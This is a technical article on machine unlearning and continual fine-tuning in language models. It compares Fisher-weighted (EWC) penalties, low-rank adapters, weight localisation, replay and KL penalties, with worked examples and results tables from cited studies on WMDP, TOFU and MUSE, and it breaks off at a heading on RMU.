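In unlearning, the forget loss replaces $L_{\text{new}}$, and the retain set supplies the old data. Most researchers compute an empirical version of the Fisher information by taking the gradient of the prediction loss on each example, squaring every component and averaging over the examples. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses this method.

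The diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights and the curvature along each is 1. EWC gives the same penalty of 1 for raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1, which does no damage, as for raising both by 1, which does damage of 2. The EWC penalty also ignores any gradient remaining from unfinished training, and it becomes less accurate as the weights move further from $\theta_0$, which strong unlearning requires.

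### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1, and the forget gain is the sum of their changes. Unlearning has to reach a gain of 10.1. EWC divides the work in inverse proportion to the Fisher values, so the first weight moves by 0.1 and the second by 10. The retain loss rises by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(10\times0.1^2 + 0.1\times10^2\right) \approx 5$$

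With a plain L2 penalty, both weights move by 5.05 and the retain loss rises by about 129. The table also includes two cases in which the target depends less on the second weight.

| Forget gain | Changes under EWC | Retain cost, EWC | Retain cost, plain L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$ | 0.1 and 10 | 5 | 129 |
| $\Delta_1 + 0.1\,\Delta_2$ | 5.05 and 50.5 | 255 | 500 |
| $\Delta_1$ | 10.1 and 0 | 510 | 510 |

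When the target depends on the first weight alone, both penalties give the same change and the same damage. No choice of $\lambda$ helps, because a weaker pull only brings more forgetting and more damage together. For a required gain $G$, the lowest possible cost in this approximation is

$$\frac{G^2}{2\sum_i g_i^2/F_i}$$

Unlearning causes little collateral loss if the target depends on at least some weights that the retained data hardly use. EWC concentrates changes in such weights where they exist, but it cannot create them.

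In the first row, EWC moves the weights a greater total distance than L2 does (10.0 against 7.1) but does one twenty-fifth of the damage. Distance from the starting weights is therefore a poor measure of harm, and some unlearning methods are designed to increase that distance.

In this example, the Fisher value of 0.1 means only that the model's predictions on the data used for the estimate hardly depend on the second weight. Knowledge missing from that data may depend on it heavily, and EWC could damage that knowledge by directing nearly all of the change to this weight. A retain loss also fails to account for knowledge missing from its data.

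### Evidence from fine-tuning

In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested EWC on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million weights. They froze the original weights and trained a low-rank adapter, a small addition to them, on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, financial text and books, with 200,000 tokens of each. After each kind of text, they estimated the Fisher information from 64 training sequences and used it to weight the penalty on later changes.

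The table shows the average change in perplexity compared with the pretrained model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a negative change is an improvement. The middle column shows the change for each kind of text just after training on it, and the last column shows the change for the first seven kinds at the end of the sequence. Replay mixes in a few stored examples of earlier text. GAIN-FFN, the paper's own method, trains only factors that scale existing parts of the network.

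| Method | Newly learned text | Earlier text at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, no penalty | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10^3$ | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10^4$ | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10^5$ | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| Adapter with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| GAIN-FFN | −17.3% | −13.4% |

Without a penalty, the model ended up worse on earlier text than before any fine-tuning. The weakest EWC setting prevented most of that damage and barely reduced new learning. With the strongest setting, the model kept most of what it had learned but improved about two fifths less on new text. Replay, with only 16 stored sequences for each earlier kind of text, did better than the two stronger EWC settings on both earlier and new text.

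These conditions favour EWC because the Fisher estimates came from the same kinds of text as the final test, so the penalty targeted the capabilities being tested. Yao and colleagues also ran plain L2 penalties and found the same kind of trade-off, so the EWC sweep does not isolate what the Fisher values add.

### Fisher information in unlearning

Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) added EWC to unlearning in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. Their model recognises seven emotions in recorded speech and has to forget individual recordings without access to the rest of the training data. In place of retain data, they trained it on copies of the forget recordings, slightly altered to shift the model's predictions towards other emotions and labelled with those emotions.

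When the model had to forget 50 recordings, gradient ascent alone cut average recall on the retained recordings from 0.995 to 0.202. The altered copies raised it to 0.651, and adding EWC raised it to 0.860. Recall on the forgotten recordings fell below the chance level of 0.143 in all three cases, so weaker forgetting does not explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from the smaller alterations used in the EWC runs, since smaller alterations tended to work slightly better anyway. Gradient ascent combined with real retain data reached an average recall of 0.996 on the retained recordings.

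The Fisher estimates in this experiment came from the forget set, the only data available, so the penalty protects the weights that matter for the recordings the model should forget. It can still help here because all the recordings serve one task, and a model trained without the 50 recordings reaches a recall of 0.982 on them. Ren and colleagues also transform the Fisher values by an inverse square root. This seems to give the most important weights the weakest protection, though they describe the opposite effect. The result therefore supports using some penalty on weight changes more than it supports Fisher weighting in particular.

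Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, allow a closer comparison. They study unlearning when the data belong to separate owners who cannot share them. Each owner trains an adapter, either to forget or to retain, and a central server merges the changes. The server can then cap the quantity that EWC penalises. For each weight matrix, it finds the closest update to the proposed one that satisfies

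$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2 \le \epsilon$$

With a single retain owner, the solution divides each proposed change by $1+\mu F_i$, where $\mu$ is just large enough to meet the budget $\epsilon$. Changes to weights with high Fisher values therefore shrink the most.

This was tested on Zephyr-7B, with the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity as the target and MMLU as the measure of general knowledge. The table shows accuracy for one proposed update under different budgets.

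| Fisher budget | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% |
| No cap | 43.0% | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 49.6% | 36.4% | 51.7% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 55.1% | 38.9% | 53.5% |

The tightest budget recovers most of the lost MMLU accuracy but also restores more than half of the forgotten biology knowledge. To test whether the cap does more than weaken the update, Shah and colleagues varied the overall scale of capped and uncapped updates and compared them at nearly equal forgetting. A plain L2 limit would scale down the whole update, so this is close to a direct test of EWC against L2. In the three close matches with the largest updates, the Fisher cap preserved between 0.2 and 1.7 points more MMLU accuracy. In the four with smaller updates, it preserved up to 0.11 points less. The retain owner had also trained on 600 MMLU questions,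 so these gains concern knowledge close to the protected data.

*FIRM* uses Fisher values a second time, as weights for averaging the owners' updates. Replacing them with uniform weights at first looked disastrous, since MMLU accuracy fell from 48.3% to 24.5%. But that replacement also let the update reach every weight in the adapted matrices instead of the top tenth by Fisher value. In a matched control, both versions changed the same weights by the same overall amount, and the difference almost vanished:

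| Averaging weights | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 42.97% | 32.76% | 49.76% |
| Uniform | 42.97% | 32.56% | 49.94% |

This control is weak evidence against EWC. The averaging weights only determine how several updates are mixed, and they cancel out wherever a single update applies. With one retain owner, they had essentially no effect on the retain side. Both versions also used Fisher values to select which model weights to change, so the control does not test how good that selection was. It does show that a large apparent benefit of Fisher weighting can come from changing fewer model weights.

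### Low-rank adapters

A penalty makes some changes expensive, while a hard limit rules them out. The most common hard limit is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only an added product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, then $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Together they contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The rank limits how many independent directions the change to each matrix can use, but not how far the matrix moves along them. Retained knowledge may depend on those directions.

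The fine-tuning results are consistent with this. Yao and colleagues tested ranks of 1, 8 and 16, and perplexity on earlier text ended 12.2%, 11.7% and 13.3% above the pretrained level, so a lower rank gave no consistent protection. At rank 8, adapting four attention matrices per layer instead of one raised the increase to 21.6%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, adapted one model separately to eight tasks and found that the loss of mathematical ability varied widely between tasks at the same rank. A stricter limit, which fixes the input and output directions that a matrix already uses and trains only their strengths, gave more consistent results. With this limit, the model kept more of its mathematical ability but learned the new tasks less well. GAIN-FFN also retained more and learned less than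 an unpenalised adapter.

In unlearning, a standard adapter can make the target material harder to remove and still fail to protect the model's other capabilities. Cha and colleagues used gradient difference to try to remove 32 memorised passages from GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights. With a standard adapter, 20 passes over the data did not remove enough. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate did, but the model lost much of its reasoning and dialogue ability, and did worse than when all its weights were free to change.

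Their remedy, low-rank knowledge unlearning (LoKU), changes the adapter's starting point and the forget loss. A standard adapter starts with one random matrix and one zero matrix. LoKU instead compares each weight's Fisher information on the forget set with its Fisher information on the retain set. It then uses a low-rank approximation to place the part of $W$ that matters relatively more to the forget set in the adapter. Training therefore begins on the part of the matrix most specific to the target. For each token, the new forget loss is

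$$1 + p(\text{true token}) - p(\text{most likely other token})$$

The inverted hinge loss lies between 0 and 2, whereas the loss that gradient ascent maximises can grow without limit. Minimising the inverted hinge loss mainly shifts probability from the true token to the most likely alternative, rather than spreading it across the whole vocabulary.

With both the new loss and the Fisher starting point, LoKU came close to unrestricted gradient difference on classification, dialogue and perplexity while training far fewer weights. Because that comparison changes both at once, it does not measure the effect of the starting point alone. Cha and colleagues report that the new loss with a standard adapter needed many more steps, and they designed the Fisher starting point to reduce that number. If the starting point protects other knowledge, it probably does so by shortening the training needed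 to forget.

### Updating only selected weights

Another hard limit is to freeze most of the network and update only the weights that seem to store the target. This amounts to an infinite penalty on the frozen weights and none on the others. It should protect retained knowledge if the selected weights hold the target and little else.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on TOFU with two models of seven and eight billion weights. They first compared random selection with three existing methods of locating knowledge. Each selected 10% of the value vectors, which are rows of weight matrices that many researchers think store facts, and negative preference optimisation then updated only those. The score was the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, so no method could gain by forgetting less. Random selection scored highest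 on both models, with 0.529 against 0.525 for the best of the three methods on one model, and 0.582 against 0.542 on the other. Two of the three methods were designed to select units other than value vectors, so the adaptation may have weakened them.

Bad localisation could explain that result, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right answer:

1. Train the whole model on the retain set.
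2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn by updating either the same vectors or another random 10%.

Knowing the true location brought no clear benefit. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average scores for the true and random regions differed by at most 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant over five runs. The same held when the chosen vectors were trained to reproduce the internal outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Evidently, many different sets of weights can produce the same forgetting.

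*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It inserted the personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with one and seven billion weights. It divided the people into six groups, three in the forget set and three in the retain set. Text about each group updated only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text in the same training updated all the weights.

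Each unlearning method received a score for how well it targeted the right weights. The score is the probability that a weight storing the data to be forgotten shows more sign of targeted change than one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best existing method, SimNPO (a variant of negative preference optimisation), scored 0.515. An oracle that ran gradient difference only on the weights known to store that data scored 0.915. The table shows the share of answer tokens that the smaller model still reproduced when the target was email addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex both choose which parts of the network to edit before changing them.

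| Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% |

The oracle forgot the most and damaged general ability less than SimNPO did. It also leaked the fewest email addresses after further fine-tuning on other people's details, though SimNPO did equally well on phone and driving licence numbers. The oracle did no better than SimNPO on the retain set.

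Lee and colleagues kept the unlearning method fixed and changed only the region, whereas the main comparison in *LACUNA* sets the oracle against methods with different losses and limits. That comparison doesn't include gradient difference on a random mask of the same size, so the oracle's advantage may come partly from how few weights it updates rather than which ones.

The models also differ in where they store retained knowledge. In *LACUNA*, the forget weights exclude the weights that store the retained people's details. Lee and colleagues trained every weight on the retain set before adding the forget data, so their true region also held retained knowledge, as the first weight does in the last row of the two-weight example. Finding the true region does little to protect the retain set if that region also holds other knowledge.

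In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to separate the shared weights from the rest. They find one circuit for the forget set and one for the retain set, where a circuit is the smallest part of the network that still reproduces the model's behaviour on the data. They write both circuits as logical conditions and use a solver to look for an assignment that breaks the first while keeping the second intact. They then train the neurons necessary only for the forget circuit with the forget loss alone, train the conflict neurons, which the solver cannot assign either way, with both losses, and freeze all others.

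When cybersecurity was the target and sentiment recognition was the skill to keep, 3.7% of neurons were forget neurons and 44.2% were conflict neurons, so the method still changed 58% of the model's parameters. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 55.5% to 26.7%, close to chance, while accuracy on sentiment recognition rose from 72.7% to 91%. With WAGLE, an existing localisation method that changed 90% of the parameters, accuracy was 29.2% on WMDP and 77.1% on sentiment recognition.

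The rise in sentiment accuracy reflects training on that task. On seven unrelated tests, average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, hardly better than WAGLE's 38.4%. With three other skills as the retain set, it fell to between 43.4% and 45.8%. When Chen and colleagues let the second stage of training update all weights instead of only the conflict neurons, average accuracy on the unrelated tests dropped by a further 5.3 points, so the restriction had prevented only a small part of the loss.

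## Penalties on changes to the outputs

A penalty on the outputs directly measures what the model does on chosen prompts, so it doesn't need the estimate of each weight's importance that weight penalties rely on. It lets the weights change in any way that leaves those outputs unchanged. The two common retain losses, replay and the KL penalty, work this way.

### Replay

Replay mixes retain examples, with their true answers, into the new training. The name comes from research on training a network on one task after another; unlearning papers usually call the same thing gradient descent on the retain set. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, take the ordinary prediction loss $\ell$ and divide it by the number of tokens $T$ in the answer:

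$$R_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\frac{\ell(y|x;\theta)}{T}\right]$$

Replay combined with gradient ascent gives gradient difference.

The replay loss does not include the original model. If that model gave a correct answer a probability of 0.6, replay pushes the probability towards 1. Replay can therefore repair damage and even improve on the original model, but a high score on the retain set may reflect examples memorised during replay.

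### The KL penalty

The KL penalty replaces the true answer with the original model's whole distribution over possible next tokens:

$$R_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(v|x,y_{<t};\theta_0)\,\log\frac{p(v|x,y_{<t};\theta_0)}{p(v|x,y_{<t};\theta)}\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$, and the inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the updated model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the penalty is

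$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 \approx 0.23$$

The penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original model's, so an answer that had a probability of 0.6 stays near 0.6. This preserves the original model's errors and uncertainty as well as its knowledge. The penalty can be applied to any text because it doesn't require a known correct answer.

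For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher information matrix, whereas EWC keeps only the diagonal. In the earlier example of an output that depends only on the sum of two weights, EWC penalises raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount, but the KL penalty does not. The KL penalty also stays accurate as the weights move away from their starting values, because it is recomputed at every step.

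At the starting point, however, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so it has no effect on the first step and acts only after the outputs have changed. It also needs the original model's probabilities, which means running the text through that model as well. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes no extra copy of the weights with a low-rank adapter, since switching the adapter off restores the original model.

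### The order of the arguments

KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places:

| Original | Updated | KL, original first | KL, updated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The version with the original model first gives the larger penalty when an old answer is lost, as in the middle row, where a token's probability falls from 10% to almost zero. The version with the updated model first gives the larger penalty when a new answer appears, as in the last row, where a token's probability rises from almost zero to 10%.

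The order of the two models in the penalty matters most after heavy damage. Suppose a correct answer started at a probability of 0.9. The penalty's strength is the size of its gradient on the answer's raw score, which the network converts to a probability. When the probability has dropped to 0.6, the gradient that pushes the score back up has size 0.30 with the original model first and 0.43 with the updated model first. When the probability has dropped to 0.01, the sizes are 0.89 and 0.07. A penalty with the updated model first therefore resists moderate drift well but does little to restore an answer whose probability has collapsed.

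Unlearning papers differ on which model they put first. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, put the original model first and call this the standard choice, and Zare Zade and colleagues do the same. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put the updated model first, as do Riemer and colleagues in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Regularised replay in ordinary fine-tuning

The best evidence that output penalties work comes from Riemer and colleagues, who fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which are open language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They used low-rank adapters with less than half a per cent as many weights as the model. Each model learned one task at a time from 1,000 examples. The five tasks were simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing the question that a text answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines.

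Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so the replay approximated it with passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and used the ordinary next-token loss. The KL penalty applied to the new task's prompts.

The table gives forgetting as the average number of points lost across six general tests, including MMLU and tests of programming and instruction following. The new-task gain is in points of BERTScore, which measures how close the model's text is in meaning to a reference text. The score was about 81 before training. Every figure is an average over seven runs per task.

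| Web texts per new example | KL weight | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Average forgetting | Average new-task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
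| 3 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Without protection, the largest model fell from 68.3 to 47.4 on the general tests, slightly below the 48.1 that the smallest model scored before any fine-tuning. Replaying three web texts per training example and adding a light KL penalty cut average forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.0, and the model learned the new task at least as well. With replay alone, forgetting levelled off, at 4.6 points with three web texts per example and 4.9 with seven. Replay also accounts for most of the extra compute, because three web texts per example quadruple the amount of training.

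A KL weight of 0.1 eliminated forgetting but also most of the learning. The penalty restricts changes to the outputs on the same prompts used to train the new task, so it directly opposes that training. At low weights the conflict did little harm, because the tasks mostly required a different style of writing and a gain of two or three points needs only a modest change in the outputs.

Penalising departures from the original model on the training prompts does not work unchanged for unlearning, because those prompts are the forget set and the penalty would block the removal. Unlearning papers therefore apply the KL penalty to retain prompts, which does not limit how far the outputs on the forget set can change.

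### KL as a predictor of forgetting

That distance may itself cause damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that KL from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere, whatever the training method. They started by comparing supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which has the model produce its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost intact, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning did not.

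To find out why, they built a test small enough to run hundreds of times. They trained a network to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label an image of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Very different output distributions could therefore solve the task perfectly. The table shows how much of the variation in forgotten clothing knowledge each measure explained in a quadratic fit ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

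| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL, original first | 0.96 |
| KL, updated first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted distance that EWC penalises predicted forgetting much less well than either order of KL. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether KL affects forgetting or only correlates with it. They calculated which perfectly accurate labelling was closest to the original model's outputs and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. KL predicted forgetting less well in a language model with three billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. They did not repeat the test with ideal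 labels on that model, and they say they cannot explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt older knowledge.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights, and agree that reinforcement learning forgets less. When an eight-billion-weight Llama model trained on MMLU questions, supervised fine-tuning cost it 38.5 points on other tasks, while reinforcement learning cost it nothing and taught it more. But KL explained much less of the pattern. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Some of their results run against the rule altogether:

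| Model | Training | New task | KL | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | Its own correct answers | MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Llama, 1B | A larger model's answers | MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| Llama, 1B | Reinforcement learning | Arithmetic | 70.6 | −0.6 points |
| Qwen, 1.5B | Its own correct answers | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | Arithmetic | 34.9 | 0.9 points |

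Part of the disagreement probably comes from pooling tasks. KL values were many times larger on the arithmetic task than on MMLU for every method, so a single correlation across tasks understates how well KL ranks methods within one task. Each estimate also used only 100 prompts. But pooling cannot explain the first two rows, where the model and task are the same and the larger KL goes with the smaller loss.

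Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and found little change in forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. They attribute the low forgetting to the training data. Models also forgot little during supervised fine-tuning when they generated fresh answers at the start of each pass over the data, but answers generated once from the original model were not enough. Training on answers the current model is already likely to give keeps both KL and forgetting low, so a correlation between the two does not prove that forcing KL down would reduce forgetting as much.

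KL on the training prompts is a useful warning of lost capabilities, but it doesn't reliably rule out such losses. A Qwen model with a KL of 3.0 still lost 14 points elsewhere. Neither paper studied unlearning, where KL on the forget set has to rise, though how far it rises is partly a choice. In a two-token example, lowering the probability of a forgotten answer from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a KL of about 1.8, with the original distribution as the first argument. Lowering it to one in ten billion gives about 20. Either reduction removes the answer for most purposes, but gradient ascent continues from the first to the second.

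### Replay and KL penalties on MUSE

In MUSE, an early test of both penalties in unlearning, Lee and colleagues combined each penalty with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimisation. They measured how well the model could still answer questions about the target text and about text it should keep. The table gives word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100.

| Forget loss | Regulariser | News, target | News, retained | Books, target | Books, retained |
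|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | Replay | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent | KL | 50.2 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | Replay | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO | KL | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

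Both forget losses destroyed the model when used alone. With replay, the model scored 26% to 50% below the retrained model on retained news and 69% to 86% below it on retained material about the books. With a KL penalty, it scored 17% to 19% below on news and 40% to 50% below on books. Lee and colleagues write that all eight methods they tested reduced the score by 24.2% to 100%, but the reductions with the KL penalty on news were smaller than that. A method that subtracts a direction in weight space also kept all of its score on news, though it removed almost nothing of what it was meant to remove.

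With gradient ascent, the KL penalty looks better than replay on news partly because the model forgot less. The KL version still scored about 50 on the target articles, far above the retrained model's 33. The replay version reached the retrained level but lost half its score on the retained data. With NPO, the KL version did slightly better than the replay version at both forgetting and retention, but neither came near the retrained level on the target articles.

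On the books, weak forgetting does not explain the results, because both KL versions forgot slightly more of the target than the retrained model did, and they still lost a great deal on retained questions. Part of the gap existed before unlearning. The original model scored 66.9 on retained questions and the retrained model scored 74.5, and a KL penalty can only hold the model at its starting point. Even measured from 66.9, the losses are 33% and 44%. The Harry Potter novels and the fan encyclopaedia share names, places and events, which makes them hard to separate.

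*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports similar results for five methods that retrain the weights. On the books, all five scored zero on the target, and their retained scores ranged from 0.0 for gradient ascent to 52.7 for the method introduced in *BLUR*. On news, gradient ascent again lost its entire retained score, while the other four, including gradient difference and NPO, kept part of theirs.

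Other methods lose much less on the same material. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning*, which redirects activations while the model runs, kept a score of 69.6 on the books with almost no correct answers about the target. On news, *Nullify* (2026), another method that steers activations without training, scored 0.51 on retained knowledge against 0.54 for the retrained model, while its target score fell from 0.63 to 0.27. So a model can withhold the target and still answer the retained questions. But neither method trains the weights to forget, so the problem that replay and KL penalties address does not arise.

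### The forget loss matters more than the choice of penalty

Replay and KL can be compared more closely on TOFU, because two groups ran the same pairs on it. The table gives the model's general usefulness, from 0 to 100, after it had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Zare Zade and colleagues did the 2026 runs, and Jeung and colleagues did the 2025 runs. The two groups used different measures in their scores, so only figures from the same year are comparable. The refusal method trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

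| Forget loss | Regulariser | 2026: 1% | 5% | 10% | 2025: 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Replay | 66.6 | 29.3 | 50.3 | 70.4 | 10.6 | 52.6 |
| Gradient ascent | KL | 67.8 | 20.1 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | Replay | 64.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 72.0 | 54.7 | 45.2 |
| NPO | KL | 64.2 | 57.7 | 57.0 | 71.5 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Refusal | Replay | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 1.4 | 25.5 |
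| Refusal | KL | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Attention smoothing | Replay | 76.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 | | | |
| Attention smoothing | KL | 77.1 | 74.2 | 73.3 | | | |

In the 2026 runs, replacing replay with KL usually changed the score by less than one point and never by more than about nine, while switching the forget loss changed it by as much as 74. In the 2025 runs, however, KL did clearly worse than replay with every forget loss once the forget set grew to 5%.

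The order of the KL arguments may explain some of this, since the 2025 formula puts the updated model first and so does little to restore answers whose probability has already collapsed. Nobody has tested that explanation. The groups also chose their final models differently. Jeung and colleagues chose between five and ten passes over the data using a score that rewarded both forgetting and usefulness.

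Attention smoothing is Zare Zade and colleagues' own method. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They make a copy of the model, flatten its attention so that it spreads more evenly over the earlier text, and train the original to match the copy on the forget set. Flattening makes names and facts much less likely but leaves grammatical words fairly predictable, so the training target is fluent and close to what the model would have written anyway. At the 5% level, this gave a usefulness of about 74 and a forgetting score of 78, while NPO reached about 57 and 73. Attention smoothing therefore kept the model more useful without forgetting less, and it did so with the same two regularisers that had failed with other losses.

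### Why a penalty that works in fine-tuning can fail here

In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient from the new task shrinks as the model learns, and replay or a KL penalty can then undo some of the drift, whereas under gradient ascent the gradient grows.

A small calculation shows the effect on a KL penalty. Suppose one raw score controls both a forget answer and a retain answer, and each starts with a probability $p$ of 0.9. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with a force of $1-p$. The penalty, with the original model's distribution first and a weight of $\lambda$, pulls it back up with a force of $\lambda(0.9-p)$. At $\lambda=1$, the push is larger than the pull by 0.1 at every value of $p$, so both probabilities fall to zero. They still fall to zero at weights up to about 1.1, but settle at 0.4 when $\lambda=1.2$, at 0.7 when $\lambda=1.5$ and at 0.8 when $\lambda=2$. The two probabilities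 are equal at every weight, so the penalty can't protect the retain answer without protecting the forget answer too.

Real models have many weights, and most pairs of answers depend on only some of the same ones. Training with a regulariser can therefore find a change that affects one answer and spares the other. The calculation applies to the weights they share. The Harry Potter results fit this reading, because scores on the questions about retained knowledge dropped sharply even though those questions drew on the same kind of encyclopaedia text that the regularisers used.

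The other weakness is that the penalties act only on the retain examples drawn during training. With one random retain example for each forget example, five passes over 400 forget examples make 2,000 draws from a TOFU retain set of 3,600, so at least 1,600 retain examples never enter the loss. A few thousand random web texts were enough in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, where the damage was to broad abilities that almost any text involves. Much of the harm from unlearning is to knowledge close to the target, which random texts seldom cover, so the choice of retain examples matters more.

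The retain set may not protect even the knowledge it covers when the prompt changes. Jeung and colleagues put a forget question and a retain question into the same prompt. A score of 1 meant that the model answered the retain question perfectly and revealed nothing about the forget question, and a score of 0 meant that it did no better on the retain question than on the forget question. One of the strongest methods trains the model towards uniformly random tokens on the forget set and uses replay on the retain set. It scored 0.72 for usefulness and 0.97 for forgetting on single questions, but 0.04 on mixed prompts. None of the ten standard combinations they tested scored above 0.28 on mixed prompts.

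When models were trained with forget losses that specify no replacement answer, including a single forget question in a prompt made the retain answer as poor as a forgotten one. The models had learned to produce nonsense whenever forget material appeared in the prompt, and no retain example had penalised this because every retain question in training stood alone. When Jeung and colleagues trained on prompts that mixed both kinds of question, the models distinguished between them much better.

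## Penalties on changes to internal activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces one activation vector for every token. An activation penalty keeps the updated model's vectors for retain text close to the original model's at one chosen layer.

A penalty on changes to the activations at layer 7 protects the sampled text more strictly than an output penalty does, provided training changes only the weights up to that layer. Identical activations there give identical outputs, because the later layers are unchanged. But the later layers can also turn different activations into the same output, so the penalty blocks some harmless changes. Training uses less memory, because it never has to run the later layers. The forget loss can also act at layer 7, where it can move activations towards a definite target instead of pushing a probability towards zero.

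### How RMU works

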